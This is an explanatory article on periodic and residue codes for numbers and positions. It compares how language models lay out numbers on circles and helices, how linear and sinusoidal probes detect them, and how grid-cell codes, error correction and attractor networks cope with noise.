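# Periodic codes for continuous quantities in language models: noise robustness and what linear probes detect

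## What are periodic codes, and what does a linear probe look for?

A periodic code represents a quantity with activity that repeats each time the quantity grows by a fixed amount, called the period. For example, a clock's minute hand is at the same angle at 2:20 and 3:20, so it shows the minutes but not the hour. The hour hand, which has a period of twelve hours, shows the hour. Neuroscientists have found such codes in cells that mammals use to keep track of where they are, and researchers who study language models have found numbers, weekdays and months laid out on circles and spirals inside the networks. The language model researchers usually use a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's internal values, fitted to predict a quantity of interest.

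### What it means for a network to represent a quantity

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in many models, whole numbers of up to three digits. At each layer, the network computes a vector called an activation for each token. Most current models are transformers, whose layers all update one running vector per token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model has learned for that token. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection, computes something, and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. No coordinate is special, because rotating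 the stream along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it leaves the model's behavior unchanged. People who look for a number inside a transformer therefore look for directions, planes and curves, and rarely for a single coordinate.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates two claims about a model's representation of a quantity, which researchers often conflate. Formation, the only one that probes test, means that a simple function of the activation recovers the quantity to within some tolerance. Use means that if an experimenter alters the representation, the model's output changes as it would have if the quantity had been different.

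Lee and colleagues want anyone who makes even that weaker claim to name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the set of inputs. They give the example of linear probes trained on a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello. The probes' accuracy depended on how the feature was described, even though the network and the board were the same. Probes for "black or white" on each square were 62 to 75 percent accurate, while probes for "mine or yours" reached 99 percent at the fourth layer.

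As a quantity varies over its range, the activations that represent it trace a curve in activation space, or a surface if two quantities vary. This curve or surface is called the feature manifold. The path length is the total distance the representation travels along the curve.

### Four ways to write 47

Take whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the number 47 among them.

The simplest code represents a value as a distance along a line. The value a is encoded as the vector a·u, where u is a fixed direction in activation space, so 47 lies 47 times as far from the origin as 1 does. The idea is older than neural language models. The earliest use of "linear representation hypothesis" that Lee and colleagues list, from 1976, concerned whether people encode numerical samples along an imaginary number line.

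At the other extreme, a code can have a hundred units, one for each value, and represent 47 by activating only the unit for 47. The pattern for 47 is then no closer to the pattern for 48 than to the pattern for 3. If each unit also responds a little to neighbouring values, so that the units for 46 and 48 are partly active when the value is 47, nearby values have similar patterns. Both versions are unimodal, meaning that each unit responds only near one value.

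Now bend the line into a circle. For a period T, the value a has the pair of coordinates

(cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)).

This pair is a Fourier feature. It places a on a circle at an angle of 360·a/T degrees. This angle is the phase, which gives the position of a within one period. With T = 100, the numbers 0 to 99 go round the circle once, and 47 sits at 169.2 degrees, almost opposite zero. With T = 10, they go round ten times, and 47 sits at 252 degrees, as does every other number that ends in 7. These numbers have the same residue, the remainder on division by 10. The shorter period also puts neighbouring numbers roughly ten times as far apart, because on a circle of radius 1 the path from 0 to 99 is about 62 long instead of about 6.2.

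The fourth way is to keep several such pairs at once. Here is 47 with the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, which Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, used to describe how three language models hold numbers in this same range:

| Period | Residue of 47 | Phase | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
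| 10 | 7 | 252° | −0.31 | −0.95 |
| 100 | 47 | 169.2° | −0.98 | 0.19 |

The periods 2, 5 and 10 all divide ten, so together they determine only the last digit. The period of 100 is needed to tell 47 from 7. A code with periods 10 and 11 could tell them apart without a long period. The residues of 47 are then 7 and 3, and no other whole number from 0 to 109 has that pair, although neither period alone can distinguish more than 11 numbers.

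A straight component can do the work of the long period as well. Add to the circle a third coordinate that grows with the value:

(s·a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)),

where s sets how far the curve climbs per step. Seen from the end, this is still the circle. From the side it is a helix, on which 7, 47 and 97 lie directly above one another at different heights. Kantamneni and Tegmark fit a generalized version, in which one straight component is shared among several circles. With four periods that makes nine functions of a: the number itself and four cosine and sine pairs. A matrix then maps those nine numbers into the residual stream.

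### Place cells and grid cells

The brain has both a unimodal code and a periodic code for position. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field, and hardly at all elsewhere. Researchers discovered them in rodents in 1971 and in humans decades later, according to the review *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance*. A place cell usually has a single field in a small enclosure but can have several in a large space. Bush, Barry and colleagues (2015), in *Using Grid Cells for Navigation*, report no pattern relating these fields to one another and no consistent relation between a cell's fields in different environments.

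Grid cells, which are most abundant in the neighbouring medial entorhinal cortex, each fire at many places that form a regular lattice of equilateral triangles across the whole floor. In *Network mechanisms of grid cells*, Moser, Moser and Roudi (2014) describe each cell by its lattice's spacing, orientation and phase (how far the lattice is shifted). A module is a group of grid cells that have the same spacing, and usually the same orientation, but differ in phase. In recordings of nearly 1,000 cells from 15 rats, spacing increased in discrete steps in every animal, and Moser and colleagues estimate that the total number of modules is probably fewer than ten. The smallest spacing is around 25 cm, and the largest recorded when Bush and colleagues wrote was over 300 cm.

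Along a single axis, a module works like one of the circles above. Bush and colleagues give the example of three modules with periods of 50, 30 and 20 cm. An animal that starts with all three at phase zero and moves 75 cm has gone round the first circle 1.5 times, the second 2.5 times and the third 3.75 times, so the phases are 180, 180 and 270 degrees. That combination does not recur until the animal has moved another 300 cm. They liken this to a residue number system, in which a list of remainders represents a number.

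Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, judge continuous attractor networks to be the most successful family of models of the circuit that produces such activity. These are recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back onto one another, and they hold a continuous value by settling on one point in a connected set of stable states. For the direction an animal's head points, the states form a ring, and signals about the animal's movement shift a bump of activity around it.

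### The linear representation hypothesis

Much of the work on language models starts from an assumption that seems to leave no room for circles. In its one-dimensional form, the linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents each feature along one direction in activation space, with the position along that direction giving the feature's value or strength. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split the hypothesis into two parts: every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and the state of the model is a sparse sum of such representations. As a formula,

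x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …,

where x is the activation, each v is a fixed direction, each f is a single number, and most of the f are zero for any given input. A feature whose f is simply the integer that a token names would put 47 on a line.

Engels and colleagues dispute the first part but accept the second. They found weekdays and months arranged in order around circles, which take two dimensions to represent. Because a circle's two coordinates could still be treated as separate one-dimensional features, they count a feature as two-dimensional only if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude can be split this way, but the cosine and sine of a phase can't, because the value of one determines the other up to its sign.

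Whether this makes the circle "nonlinear" depends partly on what the word means. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the researcher Chris Olah concedes that an earlier statement of the hypothesis had mixed up the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Linear behaviour means that features combine by addition and that a stronger instance of a feature is a longer vector in the same direction. Olah thinks this second idea is much deeper, and a circle can satisfy it because its plane is one of the things the network adds up. Engels and colleagues agree, and use "nonlinear" to mean only that the subspace has more than one dimension.

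*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) points out that scaling a single coordinate of the circle, such as the cosine, does not give more of the same thing. For the number 47 with period 10, the cosine is −0.31. Doubling it gives −0.62, which is the cosine of a different phase, and multiplying it by four gives −1.24, which is outside the cosine's range of −1 to 1 and so matches no phase.

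Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. If "linear" means one-dimensional, a single well-established circular feature would refute the strong hypothesis. The weak one is compatible with any number of circular features, which is why Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis.

### Three linear probes

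Each of the three probes below uses only weighted sums of the entries of an activation x. They differ in how many sums they use and how they turn those sums into a prediction.

A scalar probe is an ordinary linear regression:

prediction = w·x + b,

with one weight vector w and one constant b. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, round the output to the nearest integer and count it as correct only if that integer is the right one. They also try a version that fits the logarithm of the value (plus one, so that zero causes no trouble).

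A classifier probe has one weight vector for each class c, and picks the class with the highest score:

score(c) = w_c·x + b_c.

The classes can be the values themselves, a hundred of them here, or residues. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, use residues. For a period T, they train a logistic regression with T classes to predict n mod T from the embedding of the number n. Such a probe can be tested on numbers it wasn't trained on. For example, a hundred of the numbers from 0 to 999 share each last digit, so one can train on some of them and test on the rest. This doesn't work with one class per value, at least for embeddings, because a model has only one embedding for the token 42. If that embedding is left out of training, the probe has no example from which to learn the weights for 42.

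The sinusoidal probe gets round this by tying the weight vectors of all the values together. It still has a score for every candidate value a, but the weights have to be sine waves of a:

score(a) = Σₖ Aₖ sin(ωₖa + φₖ)(uₖ·x).

Each uₖ is a learned direction in activation space, and its wave has amplitude Aₖ, frequency ωₖ and shift φₖ. After training, the waves give a weight for every value, including values absent from the training set. Kadlčík and colleagues used a fixed set of waves and had the probe learn how to mix them. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) refined this design into the formula above, which has one wave per direction and learns each wave's frequency, shift and amplitude.

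For example, suppose the activation holds the cosine and sine pair for 47 with period 10, and the probe's weights for each candidate a are the same pair computed for a. By the identity for the cosine of a difference, the score for a is cos(2π(a − 47)/10). The maximum score is 1, and 47 ties with 7, 17 and every other number ending in 7. Adding the pair for period 100 to both the activation and the weights breaks the tie. The score at 47 is then 2, and the next-highest scores are about 1.81, at 37, 46, 48 and 57.

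### Noise

Those rivals matter because an activation is never exactly the vector that the formula prescribes. Write v(a) for the vector that belongs to the value a, for instance the average over many contexts in which a occurs. An actual activation is then

x = v(a) + ε,

and noise is the deviation ε, whatever its cause. In the brain much of it comes from the irregular firing of neurons. A language model can run without any randomness at all and still have noise in this sense, since the activation on the token "47" also depends on the words that came before it, and the residual stream carries a great deal besides the number.

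In the example, noise can make the decoder choose 48, an error of one, or 57, an error of ten. The larger error occurs when the decoder is off by a whole turn of the shorter circle. Codes that wind tightly often show a threshold effect, in which nearly all errors are small up to a certain noise level and rare large errors appear beyond it.

Whether a periodic code protects a value from noise is easy to confuse with whether a probe would reveal that the code is periodic. A code protects the value 47 if the best possible decoder can still recover it when ε is sizeable. This depends on the shape of the curve v(a) and the kind of noise, not on any probe. Whether a probe fitted to the activations would reveal the periodicity depends on what its weights can express and what it is trained to predict. For example, a classifier with a hundred classes could identify 47 correctly from either the circles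 in the table or one active unit among a hundred, so its accuracy alone would not show whether the code is periodic.

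## Why would several periods together protect a quantity from noise?

Grid modules with different periods can together specify a rat's position over distances far longer than any one period. This can protect the position from noise if the rat uses only a small part of that range, because most combinations of phases then match no position where the rat could be. When noise produces one of those combinations, a decoder can detect the error and often identify it.

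### Grid phases as remainders

Burak, Brookings and Fiete (2006), in *Triangular lattice neurons may implement an advanced numeral system*, proposed that grid cells use a residue number system. Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008), in *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location*, worked the proposal out in detail. In one dimension, a module with period λ registers only the phase

φ = x mod λ,

the remainder of the position x. Periods of 10 and 11 can tell 110 numbers apart, as the example of 47 showed, and the Chinese remainder theorem makes this general. If the periods are whole numbers and no two of them share a factor (such numbers are coprime), the remainders identify every whole number from 0 up to one less than the product of the periods. The periods 13, 15, 16, 17 and 19 cover 0 to 1,007,759 in this way, and 1,000,000 has the residues 1, 10, 0, 9 and 11.

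Capacity grows exponentially with the number of modules because the range is the product of their periods. With N periods of roughly λ each, that product is roughly λ to the power N. Adding one module's worth of cells therefore multiplies the range by roughly λ, whereas adding a cell to a unimodal code with one cell per value adds only one value.

Real positions and periods aren't whole numbers, and noise blurs the phases. Fiete and colleagues show how much this can reduce the range of distinguishable positions. With periods of 6.3, 11.9 and 15.4 cm, the three phases don't all repeat exactly until 2,356 cm. But at 108 cm they are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 cm, so if each phase is known only to within 1 cm, that position can't be distinguished from the starting point. No formula gives the range in this case, so they computed it numerically and found that it still grows exponentially with the number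 of modules, though with a smaller exponent. Twelve modules with periods from 30 to 74 cm, each readable to a fifth of its period, cover about 2,000 m in each direction at a resolution of 6 cm. They estimate that this takes about 50,000 neurons, compared with around 100,000 in the rat's entorhinal cortex and the ten billion or so that an idealized place code would need.

Twelve modules is a generous assumption, since Moser and colleagues put the number at probably fewer than ten. On the curve that Fiete and colleagues fitted, each module multiplies the range by about 2.7, so nine modules would cover only about 100 m. That is the low end of the distances over which rats forage, so it would leave little range to spare. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumed phase resolution. With twelve modules, halving the phase uncertainty multiplies the range by about 800. I therefore trust the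 exponential growth more than any particular figure for the rat.

### Forty in four remainders

For example, a code could use the periods 7, 8, 9 and 11, which are coprime and have a product of 5,544. It would represent the number 40 by the residues 5, 0, 4 and 7. If noise changed the third residue from 4 to 6, the decoder would receive 5, 0, 6 and 7.

If every number from 0 to 5,543 is in use, the decoder cannot detect the error, because every combination of residues is a legitimate number. It returns 3120, the number with residues 5, 0, 6, 7. A smaller error, changing the third residue from 4 to 5, would have produced 4352. A residue code that uses its whole range is therefore extremely fragile, since even the slightest error in a residue leads to a distant number.

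Suppose instead that only the numbers 0 to 55 are ever in use. The decoder can then apply a method that Fiete and colleagues describe, which is to leave out one residue at a time and see what the other three imply:

| Period left out | Range of the other three | Number they give |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 to 791 | 744 |
| 8 | 0 to 692 | 348 |
| 9 | 0 to 615 | 40 |
| 11 | 0 to 503 | 96 |

Only 40 lies between 0 and 55, so the decoder has recovered the number and identified the faulty residue without being told which one it was.

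This works for every number in the range and for an error in any one residue. If two different numbers agree in two residues, their difference is a multiple of both periods, so it is at least 7 × 8 = 56. Any two numbers from 0 to 55 therefore agree in at most one residue and differ in at least three. After one error, the received residues are still closer to those of the true number than to those of any other. If the range were 0 to 503, two numbers could differ in as few as two residues, and the decoder could detect a single error but not always correct it.

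Two errors can make the decoder return the wrong number even in the small range. If the second and third residues of 40 both change to 5, the residues become 5, 5, 5, 7. The number 5 matches three of these and 40 matches only two, so the decoder returns 5. If each residue goes wrong independently 5 percent of the time, at least one is wrong in 18.5 percent of cases, but two or more are wrong in only 1.4 percent. At an error rate of 30 percent, two or more are wrong in 35 percent of cases, so most of the protection is lost.

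Fiete, Schwab and Tran (2014), in *A binary Hopfield network with 1/log(n) information rate*, treat the general case, in which noise replaces each residue by a random one with probability ε. They prove that decoding errors vanish as the number of modules grows, if ε stays below a limit that depends on ρ, the fraction of the periods needed to cover the range in use. This limit is always below (1 − ρ)/4, so a code that uses more of its capacity tolerates less noise. In the example, where half of the periods would suffice, ε must be below one in eight.

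### The error-correction argument

Noise in the brain usually shifts every phase slightly rather than replacing one phase with a random one. Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011) give a geometrical argument for this case in the Supporting Information to their paper on grid cells as an error-correcting code.

If each phase is expressed as a fraction of its period, the phases of N modules form a point in an N-dimensional cube whose opposite faces join up, because a phase of 1 is the same as a phase of 0. As the animal walks, the point moves along a line nearly parallel to the cube's main diagonal, leaving through one face and re-entering through the opposite one. A long walk fills the cube with parallel segments. Noise moves the point off its segment, and a decoder that returns it to the nearest segment removes all of the noise except the part along the segment, which looks exactly like real movement.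 If the noise in each phase has standard deviation σ, this remaining part causes a position error of about λσ/√N.

The decoder needs the gaps between segments to be wide compared with the noise. If the range in use is far below capacity, the cube contains few segments for its size, so the gaps can be wide. Sreenivasan and Fiete calculate that, when the segments are well spaced, the gap grows as √N while the range grows exponentially. The total length of N independent disturbances also grows as √N, so the ratio of gap to noise stays roughly constant, and the outcome depends on whether σ is below a fixed level. If it is, adding modules makes large errors increasingly rare, because the total length of the disturbances varies little around its average when N is large.

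One demonstration stored the brightness of each pixel in an image, on a scale from 0 to 255, and put it through 20 rounds of added noise and decoding. The periodic code had 18 modules of 50 neurons and phase noise of a tenth of a period. The unimodal code used for comparison also had 900 neurons in total, with noise reduced by a factor of √18 to allow for its larger single population. Its error is about six brightness levels per round, or 27 after 20 rounds, and its images were badly degraded. By the formulas above, the periodic code's error should be about 0.6 levels per round, and its images stayed close to the originals.

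The argument rests on three premises: spare capacity, noise that is independent across modules, and a decoder that combines the modules. Independence is easy to overlook, but the protection can fail without it. If a common disturbance adds 1 to all four residues of 40, they become 6, 1, 5 and 8, which are exactly the residues of 41. No decoder could detect this error, however much spare capacity the code had, because the noise has moved the representation along the curve instead of off it. If every module receives the same estimate of an animal's own speed, errors in that estimate have this effect.

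The decoder, for its part, has to weigh every candidate position against every phase. When the phase noise is independent and roughly Gaussian, the best choice is the x that maximizes

Σⱼ cos(2π(x/λⱼ − φⱼ)),

with φⱼ again as a fraction of the period. This is the same sum of cosines that the sinusoidal probe can compute. For the corrupted residues 5, 0, 6, 7, it gives 40 a score of 3.17 and the runner-up in the small range, 41, a score of 2.94. But 3120 scores a perfect 4, so the decoder must also restrict its search to the range in use.

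Such a search takes many neurons. In Sreenivasan and Fiete's model each readout cell stands for one location, so the readout grows in proportion to the range, and therefore exponentially with the number of modules. They concede that the exponential advantage disappears if a unimodal code receives as many extra neurons as the readout contains, though a large fixed advantage can remain. For a 300 m range and 12 modules, the periodic code's error is about a hundredth of the unimodal code's if the readout neurons aren't counted, and a fortieth or a fiftieth if they are, assuming 1,000 to 10,000 cells per module. They also argue that the readout should be counted for both codes, because a unimodal code would benefit from one too. That is reasonable for an animal that has place cells anyway, but less obviously right for a system that would have to build the readout specially.

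A network can detect errors with less computation than it takes to score every position. *On the organization of grid and place cells* (Schwartz and Koyluoglu, 2017) simulates "constraint neurons" whose weights are nearly perpendicular to every valid pattern of activity. Valid patterns produce almost no response in these neurons, so any clear response comes from noise, and the network uses it to correct the cells that are in error.

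However, a decoder made of neurons is itself noisy. Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, took this into account and found a sharp limit on the noise in each neuron. Below that limit, a network that keeps re-encoding its values in a grid code can compute indefinitely with arbitrarily few errors. With plain repetition, by contrast, averaging N noisy copies of a continuous value only reduces the noise from σ to σ/√N. They estimate that biological neurons fall within the limit, but only when the code combines about ten periods with 3,000 repetitions, so the protection still depends heavily on repetition.

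### Coprime periods and nested periods

The codes described so far use periods of similar size, which together cover a range longer than any one of them because their cycles don't line up. In a nested code, the longest period covers the whole range, and each shorter period refines the estimate from the next longer one, much as a clock's minute hand refines the time shown by the hour hand.

Mathis, Herz and Stemmler (2012), in *Resolution of Nested Neuronal Representations Can Be Exponential*, show that this design gives exponential precision over a fixed range, whereas the residue system gives an exponential range at a fixed precision. Their rule for choosing periods is

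λₖ₊₁ = C·λₖ/√J,

where 1/√J is the typical error of one module, as a fraction of its period, and C is a safety factor. Each new period must be longer than the error that the previous module leaves, or the new module can't tell which of its own repeats is the right one. In their simulations, a safety factor of 20 brought the error down to the theoretical minimum. With a factor of 1, the finer modules brought no improvement at all.

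Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian (2015), in *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells*, ask instead which nested code needs the fewest neurons. On an 8 m track with a required precision of 1 m, a place code needs eight cells. A grid code can use six, in three modules of two cells each. The first module separates the left half of the track from the right, the second separates the quarters within each half, and the third separates the single metres within each quarter. More generally, let r be the ratio between successive periods and R the number of positions to distinguish. The code needs ln R/ln r modules, each with a number of cells proportional to r, so for a given R the total is proportional to r/ln r. This is smallest when r equals e, about 2.72. If the decoder uses all the information in the cells' responses, the best ratio falls to about 2.3.

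Wei and colleagues compare their scheme to the digits of an ordinary number, and the comparison also shows its weakness. If the tens digit of 47 changes to a 5, the result is 57, which shows no sign of a mistake. The six cells on the track have the same problem, since each of the eight combinations of active cells stands for a metre of track. A code with the fewest possible neurons has no unused combinations to reveal an error. A large safety factor restores some protection by making each period much larger than the error from the next coarser module, but it requires more modules.

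The two designs should also fail differently under damage. Burak and colleagues predict that an animal with a residue code would tolerate the loss of a few modules but, past some point, would lose track of its position at all scales at once. With a nested code, losing a module would remove position information only at that module's scale, which is fine for short periods and coarse for long ones.

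The distinction matters for the noise argument because Sreenivasan and Fiete's version needs a joint range much longer than the range in use. Kantamneni and Tegmark used periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 for language models. Together these repeat after 100, the same as the longest period alone. The numbers in question run from 0 to 99, so the joint range is no longer than the range in use.

### The threshold effect

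Both designs are subject to the threshold effect, which radio engineers knew about long before anyone recorded a grid cell. *Communication in the Presence of Noise* (Shannon, 1949) treats messages and signals as points in two spaces and modulation as a mapping from one space to the other, and derives the threshold effect from this geometry.

Suppose the vector carrying a quantity has to stay inside a region of fixed size, because signal power or firing rates are limited. One way to make the code more precise is to lengthen the curve that the vector traces as the quantity changes. If the curve becomes ten times as long, a given displacement along it corresponds to a tenth of the change in value. But a longer curve in the same region has to fold back alongside itself, which brings its strands closer together. If noise moves the vector more than halfway to the next strand, the decoder picks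 the wrong strand, and the error is the difference in value between the two, which may be most of the range.

Jumps become more frequent abruptly as noise increases. If half the gap to the neighbouring strand equals four standard deviations of the noise in that direction, a jump occurs about once in 30,000 readings. Doubling the noise raises the rate to about once in 44, while the ordinary small errors only double. The nested code with a safety factor of 1 failed in the same way.

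This geometry only requires a long curve whose strands stay apart. Using several periods is one good way to lay out such a curve, but non-periodic curves can also work. A talk abstract on the seminar site World Wide describes the same trade-off between "local" and "global" errors in a shallow network with random synapses, and reports that a highly efficient code emerges there without finely tuned neurons. An abstract is weak evidence, but the mathematical argument doesn't depend on it.

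### How carefully must the periods be chosen?

Evolution or training seem unlikely to produce periods that are coprime whole numbers. Vágó and Ujfalussy (2018), in *Robust and efficient coding with grid cells*, studied codes with arbitrary periods.

With two modules, the range depends critically on the ratio of their periods. If the ratio is 3 to 2, both phases return to zero after three short periods and the code repeats. The best ratio is the golden ratio, about 1.618, which is unusually hard to approximate with fractions. Even with this ratio, the range is only about 0.28/δ short periods, where δ is the phase error, so an error of 0.01 gives 28 periods and an error of 0.1 gives about three. Ratios very close to it can be among the worst. Vágó and Ujfalussy think it very unlikely that a biological system could find the optimum.

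The exact choice of periods matters much less when there is noise and when there are more modules. The code becomes ambiguous only where all the modules return close to their starting phases together, and with more modules this happens much farther from the starting point. Noise limits the usable range, so many of the coincidences that separate a good set of periods from a bad one lie beyond it and no longer matter. For a realistic number of modules, randomly chosen periods came close to the optimum. Noise narrows the gap between the best periods and ordinary ones by lowering the performance of the best. A system can therefore get most of the available capacity without tuning its periods, which makes it considerably more believable that grid cells use a residue code.

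The code can also work without the brain's separate group of cells for each period. In *Computing with Residue Numbers in High-Dimensional Representation*, Kymn, Kleyko and colleagues (2023) spread the whole code over one long vector, a scheme they call residue hyperdimensional computing. For each modulus m, they draw a list of random angles, all multiples of 360/m degrees, and encode x by multiplying every angle by x, so the list repeats whenever x grows by m. Adding the lists for the different moduli, entry by entry, gives a single vector in which every entry carries some information about every residue. To decode it, they use a resonator network, an iterative procedure that splits the vector back into one part per modulus. For the moduli 3, 5 and 7, this requires 15 stored vectors for comparison, while a direct search would require 105.

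With two moduli and 4,096 entries, the network decoded ranges of more than two million numbers with at least 95 percent accuracy. When Kymn and colleagues added random noise to the angles, performance declined gradually, and capacity stayed high even at high noise levels. This protection comes from the length of the vector, since 21 bits are enough to specify one number in two million and the code spreads them over thousands of entries. It can't come from unused numbers, as it did for 40, because the numbers in these tests fill the whole range that the moduli allow. However, different whole numbers get nearly perpendicular vectors, so when the decoder fails, its answer isn't especially likely to be close to the right one.

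## How do periodic codes ease the trade-off between stability and resolution?

When a brain remembers a position for several seconds, new noise keeps arriving and the errors add up, unlike in a decoder that reads a code only once. A network that stores the value in its own activity is more stable if it can settle on only a few values, but it then stores the value less precisely. Periodic codes ease this trade-off because their activity changes more across the value's range, which leaves room for many stable states that are still far enough apart to withstand noise.

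### How a network holds a value and loses it

In the simplest continuous attractor network, the neurons form a ring. Each neuron excites its neighbours and inhibits more distant neurons, so activity gathers into a bump that sustains itself after the input ends. The position of the bump is the stored value. Because the connections follow the same pattern all around the ring, the bump is equally stable at every position. The network can therefore hold any angle, but it does not return the bump to its original position after a disturbance moves it.

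Random noise, for instance from irregular firing, moves it constantly. The connections quickly repair changes in the bump's shape, but a sideways shift remains, and the next shift adds to it. Burak and Fiete (2012), in *Fundamental limits on persistent activity in networks of noisy neurons*, worked out how fast the error grows. The bump performs a random walk, or diffuses, and the variance of the stored value after a time t is

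σ²(t) = 2Dt.

If the connection between any two neurons is equally strong in both directions, the diffusion coefficient D follows from

2D = Σᵢ (gᵢ′)² rᵢ / [τ Σᵢ (gᵢ′)² φᵢ′]².

Here gᵢ′ is the rate at which neuron i's input changes with the stored value, rᵢ is the neuron's firing rate, φᵢ′ is the slope of its response to input, and τ is the time over which the neuron smooths its inputs. Both sums run over all N neurons, so the numerator grows as N and the denominator as N², which makes D fall as 1/N.

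Holding a memory accurately for longer therefore takes many more neurons. If the typical error is 1 degree after one second, it is 10 degrees after 100 seconds, and keeping it at 1 degree for that long would take 100 times as many neurons. Reading the network for longer doesn't help much. Burak and Fiete show that even an ideal observer's estimate stops improving after a time no longer than τ, because the bump keeps moving during the reading.

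Kilpatrick and Ermentrout (2012, *Wandering bumps in stochastic neural fields*) found that noise which reaches every point of the ring equally changes the bump's width but, to a first approximation, doesn't move it. Equal input to all neurons favours no direction round the ring, so shared noise is the safe kind for a single ring, although it was the dangerous kind for a residue code.

Fixed imperfections cause a second kind of error, called drift. If some connections are slightly too strong or too weak, the bump is more stable at some positions than at others, and it slides towards the nearest of the more stable ones. Cotteret, Kymn and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution spatial memory requires grid-cell-like neural codes*, simulated a standard attractor model from 1996 with random errors in its weights. Wherever the bump started, it moved to one of a few preferred positions, and noise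 then kept it wandering from there. If the drift were known exactly, a decoder could in principle correct for it, but not after bumps from different starting points had slid to the same position, because they would then be indistinguishable.

### Pinning the value to a few points

The standard remedy for diffusion is to make the ring uneven. Kilpatrick and Ermentrout multiply the connection weights by 1 + σ cos(ny), where y is the sending neuron's position on the ring and σ sets the strength of the unevenness. This produces n stable positions with unstable ones between them. Noise still moves the bump around a stable position, but the network pulls it back at a rate κ. Kilpatrick and Ermentrout define D so that the variance of a free bump's position after time t is Dt. For a bump pinned near a stable position, the variance levels off at D/(2κ).

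The price is resolution. With eight stable positions on a ring, the spacing is 45 degrees, so the network can misplace a value by up to 22.5 degrees as soon as the bump settles. The obvious response is to add more positions, but this makes the dips both narrower and shallower. In Kilpatrick and Ermentrout's formulas the depth falls roughly as 1/n², apart from an oscillation, and the bump begins to hop from one dip to the next. Over long times it diffuses again, with the coefficient

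D_eff = D / [I₀(2V/D)]²,

where V is half the height difference between the bottom of a dip and the top of the barrier, and I₀ is a Bessel function that equals 1 at zero and grows almost exponentially.

Because of that growth, pinning fails abruptly as positions are added. If 2V/D is 5, pinning slows diffusion by a factor of about 740. Doubling the number of positions cuts 2V/D to about 1.25 and the factor to about 2. With very many positions, the dips vanish and D_eff returns to D. In Kilpatrick and Ermentrout's simulations, the bump stayed in place with two stable positions but hopped often with eight. When Cotteret and colleagues ran the same model with their own noise, the bump stayed in place with eight positions but not with sixteen. The limit depends on the noise, but in both cases the network could hold only a small number of values.

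### A longer path through activity space

Cotteret and colleagues trace this limit to path length. For neurons that are either on or off, the path length is the total number of switches as the value sweeps its range. In a unimodal code each neuron switches on once and off once, so N neurons give a path of at most about 2N switches. The stable states are spaced along this path, so doubling their number halves the number of switches between neighbours, and less noise is needed to turn one state into the next.

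A periodic code lifts the limit, because a neuron that is active at eight places along the range switches sixteen times. Cotteret and colleagues consider a position p between 0 and 1 metre and define the activity of neuron i as

xᵢ(p) = 1 if (ωᵢp + θᵢ) mod L < 1, and 0 otherwise.

The neuron alternates between being active for 1/ωᵢ metres and silent for (L − 1)/ωᵢ metres, and θᵢ shifts this pattern along the track. For example, with L = 8 and a frequency ωᵢ of 64 per metre, it is active for 1.6 cm and silent for 10.9 cm, so the pattern repeats every 12.5 cm. The neurons form blocks that work like grid modules. The L neurons in each block share a frequency and have staggered shifts, so that exactly one of them is active at any position.

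Each neuron has on average ω/L active stretches per metre, where ω now stands for the mean frequency over all blocks. The path length is therefore about 2Nω/L. Cotteret and colleagues calculate that the stable states of their network lie about 1/(2ω) metres apart. If we divide the path by the number of states, neighbours differ by N/L switches whatever the frequency. For 4,096 neurons in blocks of eight, that is 512 switches. The table compares this with a unimodal code of the same size, on the assumption that its states need the same separation:

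| Code | Active stretches per neuron | Path length (switches) | States 512 switches apart | Spacing on a 1 m track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unimodal | 1 | 8,192 | 16 | 6.3 cm |
| Periodic, ω = 16 | 2 | 16,384 | 32 | 3.1 cm |
| Periodic, ω = 64 | 8 | 65,536 | 128 | 7.8 mm |
| Periodic, ω = 512 | 64 | 524,288 | 1,024 | 1.0 mm |

The path must be long without retracing itself. If every block had the same frequency, the path would be just as long, but positions one period apart would have identical activity. Cotteret and colleagues avoid this by drawing each block's frequency at random. Two positions much more than 1/ω apart then share on average only one in L of their active neurons, the overlap expected by chance.

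### How the network repairs its own state

To turn these patterns into stable states, Cotteret and colleagues set the connections by Hebb's rule, which strengthens the connection between two neurons that are active at the same position:

W = ∫ x̄(p) x̄(p)ᵀ dp,

where x̄(p) is the activity pattern minus its average, 1/L. They set the weights within each block to zero. At every time step, each neuron adds up its weighted input, and in each block the neuron with the largest input becomes active while the others fall silent. They call this a block winner-take-all rule. If two blocks of two neurons receive the inputs 3 and 4, and −5 and −2, the second neuron wins in both.

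If noise activates the wrong neuron in one block, that block's next state depends only on the other blocks, because it has no internal connections. Most of the other blocks still represent the true position, so the neuron for that position receives the most input and becomes active. This works like the residue code, where three correct residues revealed an error in the fourth, except that the network corrects errors at every step without a separate decoder.

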